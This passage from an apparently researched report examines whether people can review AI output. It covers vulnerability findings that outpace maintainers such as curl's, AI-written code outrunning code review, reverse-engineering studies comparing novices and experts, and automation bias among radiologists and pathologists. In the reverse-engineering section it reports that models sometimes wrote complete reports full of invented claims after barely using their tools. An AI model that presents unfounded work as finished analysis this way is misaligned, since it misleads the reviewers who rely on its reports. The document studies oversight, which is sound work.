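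By 2 November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. The firms reproduce each issue, decide whether it is real, grade it and write the report for the maintainers. Anthropic (2026), which publishes these counts on a dashboard, warns that "valid" includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws the maintainers will not fix because the project does not try to defend against them. It calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

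The November scan of curl shows how much that definition matters. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, which is close to the rate at which the firms find Anthropic's reports valid. But the scanner had graded 44 findings as low-severity vulnerabilities and one as medium, and the curl team kept the grade in only four cases. Hired experts and maintainers seem to agree about whether the code has a problem, but not about whether the problem endangers anyone.

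Neither group is neutral. Anthropic pays the firms, while every vulnerability that curl's maintainers acknowledge makes more work for them, and they had recently raised the threshold for giving a finding a low grade. One project also can't show how maintainers in general would grade such findings. Serious flaws are unusually hard to find in curl, because earlier AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes. Mythos found far more elsewhere. In an update on its partners' results, Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

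### More findings than reviewers

Most of the models' findings have not been independently checked. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic's list held 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, of which outside firms had reviewed 1,900, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). By 2 November, the list had grown to 37,966 candidates, and the number still unreviewed had risen from 21,119 to 31,590. Over those 164 days, the list grew by about 91 candidates a day, while the firms reviewed about 27 a day. At that pace, they would need more than three years to review the rest, even if the models found nothing new. The comparison between the two dates is rough because the later count includes findings from other Claude models.

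Anthropic has shifted some of the checking to maintainers. Of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported to them by November, it sent 3,225 without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. As far as the company knew, maintainers had patched 629.

The limit on a maintainer's side is simple to write down. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper about institutions that anyone can send material to, puts it as

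V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L the reviewer time each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. Stenberg's 2025 post gives rough values for curl. The security team had seven members, and each report occupied three or four of them for between half an hour and three hours. Stenberg worked on curl full time, but he guessed that some of the others had only three hours a week for it.

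Suppose Stenberg reads every report and two of the other six join him for an hour each. If each of the six has three hours a week for curl, they have 18 between them, enough for nine reports. At the 2025 rate of two reports a week, they use four of those hours. By late May 2026, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure*, more than one report was arriving every day. Seven a week would use 14 of the 18 hours and leave four for the rest of their work on curl. If a report takes each of them an hour and a half, seven reports need 21 hours, and the backlog grows every week.

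Better reports make this time more productive but don't reduce it. With three people spending an hour on each report, finding one real vulnerability took about 60 hours of reading when 5% of reports were real and takes about 19 now that 15.5% are. But each real vulnerability still needs a patch, an advisory for users, and someone to work out which versions it affects, while a false report needs no more work once the team rejects it. Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that a single release in October would fix 22 vulnerabilities.

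More reviewers would help for a while. Naito shows that if the load grows by a fixed proportion g each year and capacity would otherwise stay level, multiplying capacity by k delays the overload by ln k / ln(1 + g) years. Reports to curl have roughly doubled each year, so g is about 1, and doubling the team would delay the overload by about a year. Naito excludes work that a machine can check, so here the formula applies to judging and repairing flaws but not to reproducing them. The doubling may also stop. When automated testing with random inputs became common, it found many bugs at first and then fewer, and some people expect the same of AI.

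Curl's maintainers have tried to control the flow of reports instead. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so they could rest. Since 26 October they have asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, and the team saw no way to avoid that, so it still handles high-severity and critical flaws in private.

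### When the code itself doubles

Companies face the same limit with AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of changes to review roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

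As people reviewed fewer changes, automated review covered most of the difference. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at around half.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and neither did the rate of follow-up fixes. Human reviewers may have been catching few of the faults that show up quickly, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. But developers undo a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, and the company reached its target only in the last month of the data, so there was hardly any time for faults to appear in the changes made at full volume. Security flaws can stay hidden for much longer.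 Mythos found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, which a count of undone changes would not have revealed in all that time.

Close reading of code has declined at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of changes without detectable AI use got a formal review from a second person, and the rate for changes made with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. Longer changes could account for part of the decline, since a reviewer may make the same number of comments on twice as much code.

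In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide the review. The study found no sign that this removed the difficulty of keeping up, although developers who were already struggling may have been the ones who turned to AI. Many of those using AI also had to check its comments.

### Threat intelligence, which nobody can run

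Security analysts also write reports on which group broke into a company, what methods it used and whom it may target next. A reviewer can check parts of such a report, such as whether a cited source exists or an internet address appears in the victim's records. But no script can confirm which group was responsible, and the tools used in the attack may not identify it, because one group can borrow another's.

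*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of AI in this kind of work. More than twenty list hallucination, a model's invention of false details, as a concern. Only one measured how often a complete system hallucinated, and it found a rate of 4% under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce. The studies tested AI agents only where nobody was trying to deceive them, although planting false information is an obvious way to mislead an investigation.

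How well models perform depends a great deal on how researchers test them. On one multiple-choice test of security knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 91%, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. Another study had models follow an analyst's work from sorting incoming material to drafting the report, and none reached a standard that analysts would accept for describing complex attackers. Newer models may do better on both tests, but a high score on the first would still be weak evidence of ability on the second.

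Palmieri and colleagues conclude that AI should help collect and sort material while human analysts remain responsible for verifying it. This is a sensible precaution, but the studies they reviewed include very little evaluation by human analysts. The case for leaving verification to analysts rests mostly on the lack of evidence about AI, and very little on measurements of how many false reports an analyst would catch.

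## Understanding compiled programs: novices and experts with the same assistant

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does when only its compiled form is available. Security analysts do it to study malware and to look for flaws in software whose source code is secret. Researchers have measured how novices and experts do this work with and without AI, but hardly anyone has done the same for threat intelligence. AI seems to make novices much faster at understanding small programs, but there is far less evidence that novices can tell when the AI is wrong.

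### Reading a program without its source code

Programmers write source code, which contains names and comments that help other people follow it. A compiler translates it into instructions for a processor and usually leaves out the names and comments. Many companies release only the compiled version, and so do malware writers. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) cites a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in which 46.5% come from vendors that keep their source code private.

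Analysts usually start with a decompiler, a tool that turns the processor's instructions back into something like source code. A line written as `if (is_admin(user)) send_file(secret);` might come back as `if (sub_1A40(v3)) sub_2609(v7);`. The logic is still there, but the analyst has to read each function to find out what it does.

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied how people use an AI assistant to understand compiled programs. The slides for the study show a decompiler's output for one function, about twenty lines of mostly shifts, additions and subtractions on numbers called v4, v5 and v6. The assistant summarises the function in one sentence, as decrypting a block of data with TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm. An expert might recognise the algorithm from an unusual constant, 1640531527, but a novice could spend a long time on the arithmetic without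 learning what it was for.

The summary is also slightly wrong. The function selects parts of the encryption key the way XTEA does, a later version of TEA that fixed weaknesses in it. The study's answer key has the same mistake. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know that the program uses encryption, but someone who wrote a decryption program for TEA would get gibberish and know that something was wrong, even if they had never heard of XTEA.

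### Twenty-four experts and twenty-four novices

Basque and colleagues recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. The experts averaged six years of experience in reverse engineering and the novices two, so the novices were not laypeople. Everyone analysed two small programs, each with 26 functions and just over 400 lines of code. One was a server that handled commands from remote users, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Each program protected a secret file, and participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could read it.

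Participants could use an AI assistant on one of the two programs, chosen at random. The assistant could summarise or rename a function, identify a known algorithm, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions. Participants chose among models from 2024 and 2025, with GPT-4o as the default.

The file manager, for example, encrypted each user's files but stored a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of each user's key in a file that others could reach. The command for displaying a file accepted "../", which means "go up one folder", so an ordinary user could open the administrator's hash. The key depended on only two bytes, so it had just 65,536 possible values. An attacker could hash each one until the result matched the administrator's hash, then decrypt the secret file.

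Two researchers scored each write-up from 0 to 8. They gave one point for each of seven checkpoints, such as noticing the weak key, and an eighth for a fully correct solution. They graded all 96 write-ups separately and agreed on 753 of 768 points (98%). This shows that the criteria were clear, but the points weren't weighted by importance. Naming an encryption algorithm earned as much as finding the weak key. Algorithm names accounted for three of the eight points on the server and two on the file manager, and naming algorithms was one of the things the assistant did best.

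The paper reports that, without AI, experts scored 4.79 on average and novices 3.12. But these figures equal the averages of all the write-ups in its summary table, including those written with AI help. If the assistant raised novices' scores more than experts', the real gap without it was wider than 1.67 points.

### Whether the novices caught up

Basque and colleagues' main result is that novices understood programs faster with the assistant. The novices' understanding rate (score divided by minutes spent) rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a gain of roughly 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. Experts averaged about 0.08 and had no statistically significant gain. Elsewhere the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. But 0.06 is close to the average of 0.04 and 0.07, so it probably combines aided and unaided work, as the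 two average scores seem to.

The paper also reports that novices with AI matched experts, because it found no significant difference between their rates. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, points out that a test for differences cannot show that two groups are the same. With 24 people in each group, a standard test would miss a real gap of half a standard deviation about six times in ten. To show that the novices matched experts, the researchers would have needed to set the largest gap they considered unimportant and then rule out anything larger.

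The same problem affects the finding about experts. Their average rate rose slightly with AI, and a modest real benefit could easily have gone undetected. Concluding that novices gained more than experts would also require comparing the two gains directly. It isn't enough that the novices' gain was statistically significant and the experts' wasn't.

Points per minute can also double without anyone understanding more. A novice who scores 3 points in 75 minutes has a rate of 0.04. Doubling that to 0.08 could mean scoring 6 points in the same time and finding most of what there was to find, or scoring the same 3 points in half the time and missing as much as before. The paper does not give each group's final scores with and without AI, so we can't tell which happened more.

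A reviewer who only half understands a program may be able to describe it roughly, but not to notice that an analysis has missed the program's one serious flaw. One expert in the study worried that novices using the assistant would get through many programs without understanding them.

### Where the assistant helped and where it misled

The assistant did best with algorithms that people have published and reused many times. On 13 functions of this kind, it chose a name with the right meaning 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. The paper calls this difference significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, which is not significant and may be a misprint for 0.04. On 37 other functions, the assistant was right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

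Experts' time followed a similar pattern. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a summary from one of the institutions involved, reports that experts understood known algorithms up to two or three times as fast with AI. But on two functions the researchers had designed, experts with AI took at least three times as long as experts without it. EURECOM attributes this to experts spending the time they had saved on the harder parts. The assistant may also have confused them, since they returned to one of those functions up to 14 times more often. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

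Known algorithms are also the easiest part to check. A reviewer can look up the published version and compare it with the code, or run both on the same data. A custom function has no published version, so the reviewer has to work out what it does from the code, which takes much of the skill the assistant was supposed to replace.

People using AI also ended up with more labels in the code, meaning names, comments and data types. The count rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. Participants who added more labels by hand tended to understand the program better, but labels added by the assistant showed no such relationship. Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function makes the analyst commit to an idea of what it does. This is plausible, but people who already understood the program would also have had more to write down.

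#### Three reports of a flaw that did not exist

Twenty of the 96 write-ups contained at least one misunderstanding of the program, ten with AI and ten without. EURECOM writes that AI suggestions led people to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions, but that figure appears to count all 20 write-ups, including the ten done without AI.

The assistant may still have changed the kind of mistake people made. Only people using it described something that wasn't there. Three of them reported a nonexistent buffer overflow in the server, in which the program would write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The assistant had suggested it when they asked for vulnerabilities. They spent more than three times the average time on the relevant functions, and according to Basque and colleagues, all three still submitted an incorrect solution early.

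Under the experiment's rules, participants could read the programs but not run them, which made this error harder to catch. Normally an analyst could send the server an oversized input and see whether it overflowed. Proving from the code alone that no overflow can occur takes much more skill.

The slides report three false suggestions in 1,517 replies, or less than 1%. The true error rate must be higher, because this count includes only false suggestions that ended up in write-ups. One expert, for example, mentioned rejecting a false report of another kind of memory flaw. Three cases are too few to show whether experts resist such suggestions better than novices do.

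An earlier study, Yang, Grandel and colleagues, in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, gives a clearer picture of over-reliance. Forty people with experience of reverse engineering, mostly students, answered questions about short pieces of decompiled code. For some pieces, an older AI tool had suggested names and data types. In one case it had attached two of them to the wrong inputs. Simplified, the code looked like this:

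```c
postorder(tree *t, void *e, compare_function cmp) {
    ...
    result = e(cmp, t);
}
```

The function walks through a tree of data and runs another function on each item. Participants had to match its three inputs to their purposes. The AI's names make `cmp` look like the function being run, but the code runs `e` and only passes `cmp` along. Almost everyone who saw the code without the AI's names answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw the names got it wrong.

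People who answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used each input, while those who got it wrong mostly relied on the names. Finding the mistake took only basic programming knowledge and a look at one line. Across all eight questions, years of experience in reverse engineering did not significantly predict correct answers. Yang and colleagues also found that people preferred having the AI's names, even though people who had them were no more accurate or faster overall.

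#### Asking early and not too often

Basque and colleagues compared the ten people who had the highest understanding rates when using AI with the ten who had the lowest. The top ten asked an average of 1.71 questions per function and the bottom ten asked 3.43, although the two groups did not differ significantly in the total number of questions they asked. Nine of the top ten usually asked everything they wanted to know about a function on their first visit to it.

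This is not enough to base advice on, because the cause could run the other way. Someone who understands a function immediately has no reason to ask about it again, while someone who is lost will keep asking. The cause could also run the other way in the finding that people who asked the assistant to look for vulnerabilities tended to score lower. To find out whether asking early helps, researchers would have to assign people to ask early.

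### Newer models on the same two programs

In October 2026 Doria and colleagues gave the two programs to nine newer models, which worked without human help. Each model analysed each program five times. The models could use the same kind of tools as the participants and, like them, could not run the programs. Another AI model graded the reports on the seven checkpoints but did not award the eighth point, for a complete solution. Three people checked 200 of its decisions, and their consensus matched 94.5% of them.

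| Who analysed the program | Server (out of 7) | File manager (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people with the highest rates | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten people with the lowest rates | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Other six models | 0.0 to 3.6 | 2.0 to 3.4 |

This time the researchers used a test that can support a claim of being about as good. They took the difference

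D = model's average score − top human group's average score

and asked whether the results could rule out that the model was a full point or more behind, meaning D ≤ −1. Three models passed on both programs: GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. They took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager for the top human group.

For example, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro together averaged 0.43 points below the top people on the file manager, with a lower confidence bound of −0.92, so the group passed the test. On the server, the group failed because Gemini 2.5 Pro pulled its average down to 1.50 points below the top people, with a lower bound of −2.21.

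The researchers chose the human group, the top 10 of 48 people, by points per minute rather than by understanding alone, so a slow but thorough analyst might have been excluded. They ranked all 48 on each program, including the people, about half, who had used AI on it, although the paper elsewhere describes the top group as unassisted. A one-point margin is also generous if the missing point is the flaw that lets an attacker in.

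Still, with one of the three strongest models, a novice could now submit a report on these programs as good as an expert's without understanding anything in the report. In the earlier study, novices used the assistant to understand functions one at a time. Doria and colleagues had no one review the models' reports, so their results don't show whether a novice, or even an expert, would improve them. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with an AI system stronger than themselves tended to do worse than the system alone.

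A reviewer who knew nothing about reverse engineering could have rejected some of the bad reports by looking at the log. In 17 runs a model scored zero, and in about 12 of those it had used its tools substantively at most twice, yet it still wrote a complete report filled with invented claims. The log would not be enough to catch errors where a model had read the code but misunderstood it.

The strongest models also worked in a way that makes their reasoning harder to retrace. On the server, people mostly moved between functions that called one another, and about 86% of the functions they opened were ones they had seen before, compared with 8% for the three strongest models. These models mostly jumped to unrelated parts of the program, and they never renamed a function or added a comment, although they had the tools to do so. They left a reviewer only a report, without the labelled code that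 a human colleague would leave to follow. A reviewer who spent an hour checking the report would take over five times as long as the model took to write it.

#### Larger programs and private code

The two programs in these studies are small, and some of the newer models may have seen their source code, which was public before those models finished training. Spence and colleagues avoided both problems by having specialists spend over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, which averaged 16,900 lines. They also disguised many of the compiled versions, as malware authors do. In their standard test, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the cases and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%.

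GPT-6 Astra did much better when its developer tested it internally, without safety restrictions or a spending limit. It solved 99.2% of cases in at least one of four tries. But someone still has to find out which try succeeded. If a model has the same chance p of success on every independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in four is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

This reaches 99.2% when p is about 70%, so a model with that result could get as many as three in ten answers wrong.

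In the benchmark, an automated check identifies the right answer. For example, a model that has worked out a secret file format must decode several files exactly. Analysts could sometimes build such a test for real software, and then even a novice could run it. Designing the test is harder, because someone has to know which behaviour would prove the analysis right. For malware, the important behaviour may appear only under conditions that nobody has thought to try.

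### Finding planted changes in code

No study here gave novices and experts finished AI reports to accept or reject. The closest is a November 2026 experiment with ordinary source code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot, and for a third task only read the description. The researchers then planted four mistakes in each person's own two pieces and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. For example, they might add one to a number or reverse a condition. Participants had to find the changes without running the code.

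| Code | Planted changes found | Share of markings that were wrong | Estimated seconds per change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2.4% | 32.5 |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 3.4% | 41.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 66.9% | 12.7% | 87.2 |

People reviewing unfamiliar code missed more changes and marked more correct code as wrong. This suggests that they were worse at telling changed code from correct code, not just more cautious about marking code as wrong. Their results on code they had written with AI were much closer to their results on their own code than to those on unfamiliar code. Writing with AI saved about ten minutes per task, while searching for the changes later took only half a minute longer. For small tasks like these, using AI may be worthwhile unless a missed mistake would have serious consequences.

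Participants who relied more on AI did worse. They took longer to find each change when more of their final code came straight from the chatbot and when they had pasted more of the task description into their prompts. These participants might have had similar trouble with any code, but the results fit the idea that people learn about a program by making decisions about it.

The experiment partly measured memory. Participants credited remembering the original for 59.3% of the changes they found in their own code and 34.3% of those they found in code they had written with AI. Memory helped because the researchers changed code that had already passed its tests. A real AI mistake is usually there from the start, so the reviewer has no correct version to remember. Someone who misunderstood the task might remember the mistake as correct. The advantage of familiar code may therefore be smaller in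 ordinary review.

The results for skill are mixed. Participants rated their own programming ability from 1 to 5, and each step up went with 37% less time per change found, while each additional year of professional experience went with about 5% more. Oertel and colleagues estimated these effects together, so the second figure means that, of two people who gave themselves the same rating, one with ten more years of experience would take about 68% longer. If that person also rated themselves one step higher, the two effects would almost cancel out.

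With only 35 people, this is weak evidence that experience makes anyone slower. Some experienced developers may rate themselves more strictly, or have spent recent years managing other people. But the result suggests that years in a job are a poor guide to who will find a mistake. Labels such as "novice" may not be a much better guide. In the study by Basque and colleagues, five of the ten best performers with AI called themselves novices, and so did nine of the ten worst.

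## Mammograms and other scans: wrong suggestions shown to readers of differing experience

Years of experience were a poor predictor of who would find planted changes in code. They better predict who will catch wrong AI suggestions about medical scans, which researchers have tested on readers at different stages of their careers. Unlike code, a scan can't be run to check the reader's answer, and for most healthy-looking mammograms it takes years to find out whether the reader was right.

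### How a screening programme learns what it missed

In breast screening, radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) of women who mostly feel well and decide whom to recall for further tests. In standard Swedish practice, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flags something, two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman. A biopsy can then show whether a suspicious area is cancer, but the programme has to wait to learn whether any of the women it did not recall had cancer.

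In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) count a missed tumour as an interval cancer if doctors diagnose it between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial by Gommers and colleagues enrolled its last women in December 2022, and its full results appeared in January 2026.

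Even this wait doesn't reveal every miss. If radiologists overlook a slow-growing cancer at one screen and find it at the next, the programme records a success. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) notes that such cancers are often visible in hindsight on the earlier images. Estimates of the miss rate from re-reading old images range from 10% to 35%, partly because reviewers see more when they know the woman later had cancer. Some interval cancers, though, were too small for anyone to see at the time.

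Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers find, and specificity is the share of healthy women they correctly clear. Both measure how well people read scans, with or without AI, not how well they catch an AI system's mistakes.

### Twelve wrong suggestions out of forty

In the best-known experiment on those mistakes, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. The group sizes come from the journal's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

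| Readers | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of how well readers told wrong suggestions from right ones. It counts a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion as a catch, and a wrong rating despite a right suggestion as a false alarm. Inexperienced readers caught 19.8% of the wrong suggestions and gave false alarms on 20.3% of the right ones, so their ratings show no sign that they could tell the two apart. The true values may be somewhat higher, because rejecting a wrong suggestion but choosing another wrong category doesn't count as a catch. The very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, did better but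 still gave wrong ratings on more than half of the planted errors.

As Diagnostic Imaging points out, the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. The fall from about 80% to 20% therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without AI, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

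The error rate was also artificial, with 30% of the suggestions on the 40 test mammograms wrong. The rates in the table imply that inexperienced readers rated about 62% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced readers about 71%. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong and readers behaved as they did in the test, the two groups would score about 79% and 82%. Experience would then make little difference to average accuracy, although it would still matter to the few women whose mammograms came with a wrong suggestion.

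But readers might not behave the same way. The ten correct suggestions at the start gave them a reason to trust the system. Every reader saw them, so the experiment can't show how much they affected the results. A radiologist who uses good software may see hundreds of correct suggestions before an incorrect one, which could make the incorrect one even more persuasive.

Some trainees have resisted bad advice better than the veteran radiologists in Dratsch's study did, but they worked from images that someone else had already described. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents early in their training chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate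 was sound, but in only 45.3% when it was misleading. Residents near the end of their training fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

The misleading estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so someone who knew what the described findings usually mean could see that an estimate was wrong. With a real mammogram, the reader has to notice the abnormality first. Two radiologists also wrote the answer key by consensus, and they had chosen cases with a coherent diagnosis, which real patients don't always have.

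### False alarms and missed findings

An AI system can mark something harmless or miss something dangerous, and experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms than against misses. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested false alarms from a commercial program that looks for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the program had marked a harmless feature such as a loop in a blood vessel.

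The three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings of these harmless features without the program, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the three moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the three very experienced readers. With so few readers and ratings, this is weak evidence that very experienced readers are unaffected, but the effect on the inexperienced readers was large.

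The novices still gained a lot from the program. Without it they found 69% of the aneurysms, and with it they found all of them. Together, the three readers found 11 more aneurysms and recommended 12 more follow-up MRI scans for harmless features. Most patients would accept that trade-off, but aneurysms were far more common in the study than in a normal clinic, where about 2% of people have one. In a clinic, the extra scans would greatly outnumber the extra aneurysms found. The answer key is also less certain than a biopsy result, because it rests on the agreement of two senior specialists, and only one patient had the more definitive test.

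Two readers also said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. More training in reading scans would not remove that legal concern.

Experienced readers do much worse when the AI system misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But on the 14 healthy mammograms that the system had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

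That improvement may have come from the suspicion scores displayed beside the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy mammogram on which none of the AI's marks scored above 35%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly flagged it when reading alone, but only two did with AI. A low score can reassure a reader who was already worried, even though the mark counts as a false alarm.

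The readers also looked around slightly less when the system had missed a cancer, fixing their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. A related experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that AI support made radiologists look longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and that their accuracy improved. This narrower search helps when the marks are in the right place, but it makes readers less likely to find a cancer somewhere else.

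### Rare errors in lung pathology

Harm looked much rarer in a trial with a more accurate AI system. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases from tissue images, with and without an AI model, in sessions four weeks apart. With the model, accuracy rose from about 76% to 88% for the four junior pathologists and from about 91% to 95% for the four senior ones.

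Pathologists who had been right without the model adopted its wrong answer in only 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%). But the model was wrong in only 120 readings, which came from just 15 cases because all eight pathologists read every case. In 93 of the 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's mistake. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong in the session without the model, so most of the matches weren't deference.

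The counts also give the two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. In 34 readings, the pathologist was right when working alone and the model was wrong. The pathologist kept the right answer in 22 of these, a relative self-reliance of 65%. In 797 readings, the pathologist was wrong when working alone and the model was right. The pathologist reached the right answer in 473 of these, a relative AI reliance of 59%. The pathologists therefore gave up their own answer in 59% of the cases where they should have and 35% of those where they shouldn't have. They were much more discerning than the people who judged hotel reviews. These figures are approximate because people sometimes change their minds about an image after four weeks for no particular reason.

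The pathologists made more mistakes by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Of their 438 wrong final diagnoses with AI, 344 came in readings where the model was right. The model alone was right in 97.7% of cases, a higher rate than even the senior pathologists achieved using it. If the pathologists had accepted every answer, they would have made fewer mistakes on these cases, but nobody would have caught the model's mistakes.

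### Why readers miss more when cancers are rare

These experiments contained far more disease than readers normally see, and that changes how people read. As in seeding errors, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. None of the radiologists reported noticing, and they missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in its daily work.

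The usual explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d') stays about the same. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe this pattern as a consistent finding in research on visual search, and cite experiments in which professionals show it much as novices do, so training doesn't remove it.

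Feedback about past decisions seems to be part of the cause. When people repeatedly learn that they were right to report nothing, they become more reluctant to report anything. In one mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues discuss, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too quick to report cancer instead. Screening radiologists normally get the opposite feedback, because follow-up tests reveal false alarms, while a miss may take two years to come to light.

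*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how AI support interacts with this shifting threshold. Radiologists reread 758 old screening mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it. A cancer registry and two years of follow-up established which women had cancer. The statistic d' measures how well readers told mammograms with cancer from healthy ones.

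| Who read the 758 mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in normal screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |
| AI system alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 |

The study radiologists flagged far more women than the original radiologists had, as expected when half the mammograms show cancer. But their d' was also much lower, which a change of threshold alone would not explain. They also had no earlier mammograms for comparison and no information about symptoms or past biopsies, which probably made the task harder.

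With AI, the readers missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. Their sensitivity fell, but their d' rose because they also stopped recalling 71 healthy women. The researchers had set the system to flag about as many healthy women as an average radiologist does in normal screening, and its marks moved the readers towards that rate. In a real clinic, where readers start from a sensitivity of 61%, the same effect might lead them to find more cancers.

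### A large trial in ordinary screening

The Swedish trial tested AI where cancers were as rare as usual in screening. Gommers and colleagues report that it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read the rest. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

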